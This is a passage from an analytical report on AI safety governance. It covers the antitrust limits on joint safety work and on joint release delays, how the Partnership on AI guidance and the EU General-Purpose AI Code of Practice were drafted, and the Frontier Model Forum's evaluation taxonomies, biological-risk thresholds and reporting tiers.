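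Whether the joint promise is necessary to the testing depends on the kind of risk A and B face. It is necessary in the assurance game, where A's tests are useless unless B waits too, but not in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where they remain useful when B ships. Even when the promise is necessary, the benefit is mainly that the public avoids an accident, and the engineers' case suggests that a court may not count that benefit.

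Some alternatives carry much less risk but provide less assurance. Each company could decide independently to delay and announce its decision publicly. Holland & Knight suggests that companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable for development. Neither approach binds a rival that changes its mind, but a government order would, and obeying one is not an antitrust offence.

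### Safeguards and where they stop working

When rivals meet, trade associations ordinarily send the agenda to members' lawyers in advance, keep a competition lawyer in the room, and record the discussion. If an engineer moves from a test result to the planned launch date, the lawyer ends the conversation. Mondaq also advises companies to define a project narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange, keep their business decisions independent, and consider whom the project might exclude. These precautions suit an exchange of jailbreaks, where the risk is that someone also shares commercially sensitive information. They can't make a joint delay lawful, because the agreement itself breaks the law and minutes would only record it.

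A developer that tests a competitor's unreleased model may learn things about the product that have nothing to do with safety. An intermediary, such as the staff of a coordination body or an outside laboratory, could avoid this by running the test and passing on only the results that indicate danger. But competitors can also collude unlawfully through an intermediary. Mayer Brown describes two recent US appeals court rulings on pricing software used by competing sellers, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. By the same reasoning, a body that collected its members' release plans and suggested dates to each of them would probably be at greater legal risk than one that never asked for the plans.

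US statutes protect some joint work:

- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** of 1993 guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and testing that companies carry out under a contract. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. A 2004 amendment extended the Act to organisations that develop standards, although the clause on the rule of reason names the organisation and not the companies that take part in it. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause.
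- **The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act** of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber-threat information from antitrust law altogether. The exemption covers threats to information systems. It would fit a prompt that hijacks a software agent better than one that extracts a recipe for a toxin. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025 and afterwards extended it only for short periods, so a body should check that it is in force before relying on it.

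The 2014 policy statement doesn't depend on that Act, but it gives companies less protection. It sets out the views of two federal agencies, which don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

Companies can also ask for an opinion before they start. In a *business review*, the Justice Department looks at a proposed project and replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The FTC gives advisory opinions on request. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the business review because they would have described their plans to a prosecutor and would be more exposed if the department then declined to answer. In a favourable letter, the department states only its present intention, which new leaders may not share. The antitrust division's head stepped down in February 2026, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July,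 according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Omeed Assefi was speaking for the division as acting head in April, as Semafor reported in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, was in charge.

The agencies have had no general guidance in place since December 2024, when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines. Those guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together held no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rival efforts existed. Felstead doubts that either test would have helped the largest AI developers. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

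Felstead proposes several remedies. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least state that they will judge it under the rule of reason. The Justice Department could invite developers to request business reviews. Congress could pass an exemption modelled on the one for cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this, covering the exchange of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models, and Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. As worded, though, the bill would protect the sharing of a jailbreak, which is already fairly safe legally, and would do little for a promise to delay. For pauses, Felstead would amend the 1993 Act to allow restrictions on output that respond to a defined risk through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This is the only proposal that directly addresses the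 three-month delay, and it needs a vote in Congress.

### The dispute over an exemption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote, quoted by Holland & Knight, mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call for a slowdown the same day.

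Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, did not think the companies had to wait for permission. He said on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and that such work had ample precedent, for example among airlines (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than this suggests. Airlines share reports of near-misses, which is similar to AI companies telling each other about a jailbreak. But airlines have no general right to agree on how many flights to offer, and an agreement between AI companies on the pace of development is closer to that.

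Others thought an exemption would mainly help the companies asking for it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, warned that it would entrench the leaders. Lawmakers, regulators and other small companies had similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the developers were "asking for barriers to entry". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument works well for shared tests and warnings, but it doesn't change the legal position of a joint slowdown.

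The Justice Department responded cautiously. On 17 September Woodward said that the government was considering an update to its guidance on sharing information about cyber threats, that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and that none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. An updated cybersecurity statement would make exchanging threat data safer still, but, as Mondaq points out, it would not necessarily cover agreements about release dates.

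Most of the experts who answered a Chamber of Commerce poll in November also opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance instead. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its respondents, so the poll is at best a rough guide to expert opinion. One respondent would have accepted an exemption. Another opposed one, arguing that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition.

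Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act without waiting for the agencies, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely reach similar views in public. Whatever the outcome, the suit makes it look riskier for each company to announce its own delay, the cautious alternative to a joint promise, because a chief executive who says "we will slow down, and others should too" is addressing competitors as well as the public.

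By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation, including speed limits on AI development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A legal duty to slow down would spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing with each other to do so. But Ferguson had said in September that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". A legal duty would not resolve that objection, since a rule that large developers can easily afford to follow may still keep small ones out.

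## From a question to an agreed text

Once a coordination body knows what its members may lawfully discuss, it can start work on a text. Someone has to choose the question, recruit a group, write a draft, ask other people for comments, settle the disagreements, publish the result and revise it later. A body can do each step in several ways, and its choices affect how strict the text is and who will follow it.

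Two projects have enough public records to follow from start to finish. The Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment went from a workshop to a first edition in six months of 2023. Foundation models are large models that others can adapt to many uses, which include frontier models and many weaker ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, organised the work. It is a regulator, not a coordination body, but it also had to get rival companies and their critics to work on one text.

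### Choosing the question

*Our Process* lists the Partnership on AI's criteria for taking up a project, which it calls a workstream. The Partnership must have the skills, data and access to experts to make recommendations. The issue should be one on which a non-profit with members from several sectors has something concrete to say in the public interest. The project should fill a gap in the Partnership's other work. Partners should also be committed to it, for example with money or staff time, and there should be some prospect that they will adopt the result.

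The last criterion keeps the staff from spending a year on a text that nobody uses. It also gives companies some control over the agenda, because a project they neither fund nor attend will probably fail that criterion. The ban on facial recognition that Access Now wanted would have had trouble meeting it.

A steering committee spent about six months looking for a subject for the deployment guidance. Its members came from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the ACLU and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* explains that they settled on how developers release large models, because that decision affects everyone who later builds on a model or uses it. There was no consensus at the time on which risks mattered most, but people who disagreed about the risks could still work together on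 a text about release.

The EU's drafters could not choose their question, because the AI Act had already set it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the provisions on it underspecified. The Code had to supply the missing detail. The drafters could not drop a subject just because companies disliked it, but they also had to stay within what the Act requires.

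### Recruiting the group

A coordination body can invite participants or let anyone apply, and the Partnership on AI mostly invited them. It co-hosted its workshop with IBM in April 2023 and set up a working group in July. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names 15 members of the group. Eight worked for companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research institutes and policy groups, and two for the Partnership itself. Although the Partnership's rules balance its board between companies and non-profits, company employees outnumbered outside experts in the group that worked on the text. More than 40 institutions contributed, but that figure includes institutions whose people only came to a meeting.

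The Partnership had tried a more open method a few years earlier, for a project on documenting machine-learning systems. *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* (Yang, 2019) describes an online forum that anyone could join, with numbered drafts open to public comment. An open forum mainly attracts people who have time and already follow the subject, so the Partnership also worked with a University of Washington laboratory that seeks out the communities policymakers are least likely to consult. Such outreach takes time and money, but without it a body will hear mostly from professionals.

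The AI Office issued an open call in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the kick-off meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the AI Office counted more than 1,400 participants by the end. They included developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil-society groups. The Office divided them into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with assessing *systemic risk* (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through company governance.

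A group of 1,000 people can't negotiate a text, because discussing a single clause would take 33 hours if each person spoke for two minutes. In practice, most participants commented on a text that a few others had written.

### Who holds the pen

Whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of power, because the wording stays unless someone argues successfully for a change. An engineer from a member company knows what a test costs and where it fails, but has an employer with an interest in the result. The body's own staff have less of a conflict of interest, but may know less about unreleased models. Independent experts can be both knowledgeable and distant from the companies, if the body can find some who are willing to do months of work.

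The Partnership gave the job to its staff, led by Madhulika Srikumar, then its head of AI safety. The AI Office picked independent chairs and vice-chairs from applicants, ending up with 13. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names the nine responsible for safety. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had been in the Partnership's working group in 2023. Few people know this field well, so the same people tend to work on several projects, and a phrase or idea from one text can easily reappear in the next.

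Writers must also decide what to start from. Companies' existing policies are the easiest material, since no company will object to a rule it already follows, but the group may then merely write down current practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI's effects on society, complained that the Code's third draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised.

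### Consulting

The Partnership on AI released its guidance on 24 October 2023, a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and only then took comments, until 15 January 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2023). Governments therefore had a text to read at the summit. But directors from Meta, IBM and Intel had already praised the guidance in the press release, which probably made it harder for outsiders' comments to lead to large changes.

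The AI Office received almost 430 consultation submissions before the chairs wrote anything. It then asked for written comments on each of three drafts.

| Version of the Code | Date | Time for written comments | Form of the safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 2 weeks | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days | Commitments and measures, with first examples of performance indicators |
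| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 16 commitments, no performance indicators |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | A separate chapter with 10 commitments |

Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and more than 1,600 over the three rounds. They also answered the chairs' questions in live polls. Commenting several times on an unfinished text gives people a better chance of changing it than commenting once on a finished one. But the deadlines were tight. The three comment periods totalled about 60 days, compared with 83 for the Partnership's single period, and the second ran over Christmas. A large developer can assign several lawyers to a long draft for two weeks, while a small charity may have only one person, who also has other work.

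Developers also had the advantage of meeting the chairs in separate workshops in every round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. By the third draft, the chairs were planning extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), but most of the Code's structure was already in place.

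### Settling disagreements

Suppose a working group is writing a rule on how quickly a developer must report a serious incident to the government. The civil-society members want 24 hours, an academic suggests 72, and the companies want no deadline. The group is tired, and someone proposes "promptly". Everyone accepts because each can read the word as what they wanted, but the agreed text doesn't settle whether there is a deadline or how long it is.

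It could instead set seven days as the minimum and 24 hours as good practice. It could let the chair choose 72 hours and publish the reasons. Or it could print the competing versions with their supporters' names, which takes longer to read but lets a legislator see exactly what the dispute was about.

Each of the Partnership's guidelines lists "baseline practices", which are suggested minimums, and "recommended practices", which go further. For a frontier model available only through the developer's own service, an independent audit is a baseline practice, while a written *safety case*, an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop, is only a recommended one. Having two levels lets a group keep a demanding idea that some members won't accept as a minimum, but a company can follow only the baseline and still say it follows the guidance. The Partnership also states that the text should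 not be read as the views of the individual contributors or their organisations, so a company hasn't agreed to the text just because its employee helped write it.

A later Partnership project left its disagreements visible in the published text. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) reports on a workshop about models that anyone can download. Its table lists 15 ways of reducing risk and marks which kind of organisation should be mainly responsible for each. Seven of the 15 have at least one question mark, meaning that a role "merits exploration". For example, participants hadn't settled who besides the original developer should test a model for misuse.

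In the EU, the chairs decided what the text said. Participants could object but had no vote, so no company or campaign group could block a clause. This made it possible to finish in under a year with 1,000 people involved. It also gave participants who lost an argument with the chairs a reason to take it to the press or to the Commission, which still had to assess the final text.

### The Forum's closed procedure

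The Frontier Model Forum does almost none of this in public. It holds regular expert meetings without an open call for participants, and publishes the resulting briefs and reports without the earlier drafts or the objections. This process is quick, and the Forum averaged about one document every seven weeks up to July 2026, though most are much narrower than the Code.

Privacy also helps members be candid, but if a Forum brief has no deadline, readers can't tell whether nobody suggested one or a member refused it. In the EU's procedure, anyone can compare the drafts and see what was removed.

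A body can combine the two methods by having a small closed group write a technical draft and then having a wider group comment on everything except details that would help an attacker. The Partnership came fairly close to this in 2023, but it published the text as guidance before the wider group had commented.

### What the Partnership's guidance says

The Partnership varies its advice by the model's capability and by how the developer releases it. It has three types of model:

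- **Specialised narrow purpose**, such as a music generator.
- **Advanced narrow and general purpose**, which includes chatbots and image generators.
- **Paradigm-shifting or frontier**, meaning models that go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

There are four types of release. In an *open* release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In a *restricted* release, customers use the model through a service the developer controls. *Closed development* limits access to the developer's staff and a few outside testers, and a *research release* is for demonstrating a technique. A developer selects its combination on the Partnership's website and gets a list of guidelines.

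The longest list has 22 guidelines and applies to a frontier model with a restricted release. Before training, the developer should look for new kinds of risk and publish a testing plan. Before release, it should test the model, let outsiders test it too, and commission *red-teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave. After release, it should monitor how people use the model, report incidents and have a procedure for withdrawing the model. Other guidelines cover human rights, environmental effects and the pay of people who label training data. Only 10 of the 22 apply to a specialised model with an open release.

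The Partnership gives no list for open releases of frontier models. It advises developers to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider opening a model only once they have shown adequate safeguards. If something goes wrong, a developer can switch off its own service but can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

The categories are not entirely clear. The Partnership on AI gives GPT-4 and Claude, leading models in 2023, as examples of the middle type. The strictest advice was therefore mainly for future models, which may have made it easier for companies to accept. The Partnership's website treats a model as frontier if it meets any one of four criteria, including the ability to take actions in the real world. Most leading models now work as agents, so they would qualify. But according to the checklist in the Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation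 Model Deployment* (2024), a model "could be" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, which leaves it unclear whether meeting only the one about real-world actions is enough.

### What changed in the EU's safety chapter

The final safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. They must write a safety framework before release and keep it up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework sets out when the developer will run evaluations, which categories of risk it considers, how it will reduce them and who is responsible. Most leading developers already had such a frontier safety framework. The Code made the contents of these frameworks more uniform and gave a regulator reason to review them.

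The chairs added examples of key performance indicators, which measure whether a company has met a commitment, in the second draft and removed them in the third. LexisNexis (2025) describes this as a move from prescriptive rules to expected results, with more room for developers to choose their methods. The move is defensible because testing methods change quickly and a fixed indicator might soon measure the wrong thing. But without indicators, a regulator has to judge case by case whether a developer has done enough.

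Civil-society groups thought the chairs had conceded too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft's safeguards were considerably weaker than the first's, with fewer risks in scope and less protection for whistleblowers. ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general-purpose AI* reports that several organisations accused the Commission of yielding to large technology companies, and that the companies still found the draft too restrictive. Each side had a reason to ask for more whatever the draft said, so complaints from both don't show that the text was balanced.

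The drafts don't show how much influence the companies had either. The changes to the indicators and the whistleblower clauses favored developers, who had more time with the chairs. But the text became stricter on outside testing. Some in industry wanted the Code only to encourage such testing, but the third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves, which the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed. Comparing the written submissions with the later drafts clause by clause would give much better evidence than either side's complaints.

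### One clause in two versions

The clause on outside testing shows how much a commitment can depend on its wording. In the first draft, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, developers were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", following the Office's guidance "where available".

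A developer could satisfy the clause by doing very little, even though it sounds strict. It doesn't define "sufficient" or "appropriate", and no one was required to write the guidance that might have defined them. A company could have given a friendly consultant two days with the model and claimed to comply, and the AI Office would have had little basis in the text to object.

The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires adequately qualified independent evaluators to test the model unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least about as safe as an earlier model that already serves as a reference. The second covers a developer that looked for qualified evaluators in good time but found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that uses this second exemption must also treat the missing tests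 as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This clause is better, even though it has more exceptions. A regulator can ask for the public call and its dates, and the consultant with two days would have to meet a qualification standard. The exemption for similar models is the weaker part. A developer that releases small updates every few months may rely on it often, and the developer is the first to judge whether an update is similar enough.

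Several clauses in the Partnership's 2024 checklist have the same faults as the Code's first draft. The last column of the table below gives invented alternatives with arbitrary figures.

| The Partnership's wording | What is wrong with it | A version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators should get "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time" | Undefined term | The same access as the developer's own testers, for at least 20 working days |
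| "Notify appropriate regulators and partners of critical incidents according to established criteria" | No deadline, and no definition of a critical incident | Notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning that the model contributed to a death |
| Publish a "key ingredient list", which "can include" computing power and architecture | A requirement that turns into a suggestion | Publish both, or say which one is missing and why |

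The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) shows that a large group can agree on deadlines. A developer must send its first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if the model is involved in a death.

The Partnership is also exact in places. It says that developers should pay data workers above the local living wage, or hire contractors who do, and a worker could check this against a payslip. It had already worked out the details in separate guidelines on data work. On incidents and outside audits, the Partnership noted in the text that practice was still developing. Giving that reason for a vague clause is more honest than hiding the gap behind a word like "appropriate". A group in this position could also set a date for replacing the vague clause with a firmer one.

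The EU's chairs dealt with changing methods differently. Under the final chapter, developers will often have to use at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The duty therefore becomes stricter as methods improve, without a new draft. But developers do much of the work that determines the state of the art, so the standard will rise slowly if they invest little in testing.

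### Publication and signatures

The Partnership on AI asked for endorsements of its guidance and had more than 10 by the end of 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). An endorsement has no legal effect. The Commission asked companies to sign the Code, a more serious step, although signing is voluntary.

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August. The current list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 companies that accepted all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Dividing the Code into chapters let xAI avoid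 two of them, but xAI might not have signed at all if it had had to accept the whole Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), the Commission holds that the Code only helps companies meet duties they already have. Two years earlier, a Meta vice-president had praised the Partnership's guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. The two texts differ in many ways, including that nobody could enforce the Partnership's guidance against Meta.

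Other important developers haven't signed the Code either. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 foundation model providers that the Partnership tracks. Eight have signed. The other five are Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek, Meta and Stability AI, all of which have released models with open weights. The Code may suit developers that control their own service better than those that give their weights away, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral has also released open models and did sign.

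The Code's legal effect is indirect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way for signatories to show compliance with the Act. The AI Office said in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under the Act but must find their own way to prove that they meet them.

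When the Code came out, the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties behind it. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the Office gained that power over new models in August 2026 and will gain it over older ones in August 2027. So there has been little time to see whether the Office will accept a developer's reading of a vague clause.

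### Revising the text

The Partnership planned to update its guidance in spring 2024 and revised it in stages over that year. Comments on the first edition had stressed that developers of foundation models share responsibility for safety with the companies that adapt the models, host them for download and build products on them. The Partnership and GitHub, a platform for sharing software, discussed this with 50 experts at an April 2024 workshop, described in the Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024). The table with the question marks followed in July. In November the Partnership published checklists for three common situations, one of which is a company using a frontier model inside its own products without releasing it. The Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) then offered the process to the EU's drafters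 as a model and advised them to expect revisions.

Public comment clearly changed the scope of the guidance. It did less to make the existing clauses more precise, since the checklist still had no incident-reporting deadline a year after the first edition.

The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Much of the argument over words such as "adequately qualified" will probably move there. Its members are the companies that signed, so the civil-society groups that commented on three drafts will have less say in what the final text means.

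## What the working groups propose

The working groups' proposals differ most in how much a company must do to follow them. To adopt a shared vocabulary, a company only has to use terms the same way its rivals do. Other proposals cover when to add safeguards, what to publish, or how to score a weakness, and a few call for companies to slow down. A proposal is specific enough to act on if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether a company had followed it.

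### A shared vocabulary

On 20 December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published two taxonomies of safety evaluations, one for pre-release tests in general and one for biology, to settle the terms companies use for their tests. If one company says it "red-teamed" its model for biological risks and another says it ran an "uplift study", a customer can't tell which did more. The biology taxonomy sorts evaluations by methodology (the study's design) and domain (its subject).

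Its later briefs on biology keep returning to the same few methods:

- In a **benchmark evaluation**, testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers.
- In **red-teaming**, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.
- In an **uplift study**, testers measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

These methods measure different things. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), benchmarks are useful for showing whether a model has harmful knowledge or can do biological research on its own. Red-teaming by biosafety experts is suited to testing whether it can come up with ideas for a threat, and uplift studies are better at showing whether it helps non-experts overcome practical obstacles. A model could do very well on a benchmark and still add little to what a novice can find with a search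 engine, and that comparison matters most for misuse by amateurs, so a benchmark score alone is not enough to assess that risk.

Adopting a taxonomy takes little effort, since no company has to change a test or delay a product. This may be why the Forum started with definitions (its first brief, in October 2023, explained red-teaming). A body could check that its categories are clear by asking people at several companies to independently sort descriptions of the same 30 past evaluations. Wherever they disagree, a definition needs work. They are likely to disagree about studies that mix methods, such as one in which novices get help from a model while experts attack its safeguards.

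### A threshold for dangerous biology

A threshold is more demanding because a company must act when its model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used in training. A capability threshold is defined by something dangerous that a model might be able to do. With an outcome-based threshold, testers start from a harmful scenario and measure how much the model would contribute to it. A risk threshold is a maximum likelihood or severity of harm. For biology, companies mostly use capability thresholds because a capability is easier to measure than a risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

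By May 2025, all six members' frameworks included some version of a threshold the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Most versions also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives each company's version at that time.

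| Company | Whom the model would help | How much it would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
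| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Other resources available now |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

The Forum presents this as an emerging consensus. The companies do agree on what to worry about, but much less on when to act. Every version of the threshold for acting depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that each developer still has to judge what the word means, and that this may make it hard to compare companies.

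The choice of baseline causes as much trouble. In an invented example, a company gives novices a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a weapon. With the model, 30% succeed, compared with 20% who use only today's public resources and 10% who would succeed with only those of 2021. The model raises the success rate by half over today's baseline but triples it over the 2021 baseline. Two companies could run the same study on the same model, and only the one using the older baseline might decide that its threshold had been crossed.

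The Forum sees merit in both updating the baseline over time and fixing it to a particular year. If the baseline is updated, each new model may look like a small step beyond the last, even as the total danger grows. A fixed year prevents this but becomes less realistic as public tools improve. It is also awkward to test, because participants would have to work without anything published since that year. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still left the choice open.

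The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessment or stronger safeguards, not to require a company to stop, since an attacker with good information would still need a laboratory and materials. No single test can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence about what the model can do, from expert-level scientific reasoning to help with acquiring materials, but it doesn't yet know which combination is enough. That uncertainty reflects the state of the science, but it also allows a company reluctant to declare the threshold crossed to keep asking for more tests.

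### The technical reports on frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum's five technical reports describe how to put a frontier safety framework into practice. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), covers testing. Developers begin with threat modelling, working with specialists to identify who might cause harm and how. They then run a set of evaluations and analyse the combined results. The evaluations vary widely in cost and strength of evidence, so a developer might save the expensive ones for models that do well on the cheap ones.

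The most recent report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, came out in February 2026. All the Forum's members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their frameworks, but the Forum says that setting thresholds for these threats, testing for them and developing safeguards can all be difficult.

In the June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says that working out an acceptable balance of risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from diverse stakeholders. A board of six company directors can't supply this, so by the Forum's own account its working groups can improve the tests but shouldn't decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

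A body could test whether a threshold is specific enough by removing the names from a file of past test results and sending it to the safety teams of all six members. Each team would decide separately whether the model had crossed the threshold and what the developer should do next. If their answers differ, the wording is too vague and the companies are still making the decision. A more specific threshold might count as crossed when novices with the model succeed 1.5 times as often as novices with the resources available in 2023, in a study of at least 200 people. The developer would then hold the model back until outside testers had failed to defeat its new safeguards. These figures are arbitrary, and any fixed number might come to measure the wrong thing as methods change, a problem the EU's drafters had with performance indicators. Setting a date to review the number would partly solve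 this.

### What to publish about biological tests

Outsiders can't tell whether a company has applied its threshold properly unless they see some of the results, but the results might help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, divides the information into three tiers:

- **Public.** The research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the models tested, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations.
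- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and detailed analysis.
- **Private**, usually limited to the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies. Specific weaknesses in a model, the data that made it better at a biological benchmark, and private test sets.

Suppose a company runs an uplift study and finds that the model helps novices only slightly. It would publish the design, the participants' backgrounds, the success rates and the limitations, but share the full attack scenario only with trusted experts. If a participant had found a way to extract hazardous information, the company would tell only those who needed to know, at least until it had fixed the weakness or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

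The tiers are less definite when the results are bad. The brief lists 18 types of information, and for eight of them the right tier may depend on the outcome. A company whose model has crossed a threshold may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts also told the Forum that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should be more open than usual, so that others can check the claim. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they mean the public learns the most about the least worrying models. A reader of a very short report can't tell whether the company is hiding a danger or is just reluctant to publish.

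The experts also disagreed about *model enhancements*, the extra training or tools that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it, because an attacker might try harder. Many therefore wanted companies to publish these details, but there wasn't enough consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing more general information instead, such as how many hours testers spent.

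Published reports suggest that companies leave out details for reasons besides danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, to compare reports on three leading models of spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details missing from the other two. If one company could safely publish a detail, its rivals could probably have published the same kind of detail about their own tests.

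A list like STREAM is also an example of a specific disclosure rule, because an outsider can check whether a report includes each item. The tiers could work the same way if, for every type of information, a company had to either publish it or state that it had withheld it for security reasons and name the outside body that had seen it. Readers could then tell whether an omission was justified or careless.

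### Scoring a jailbreak

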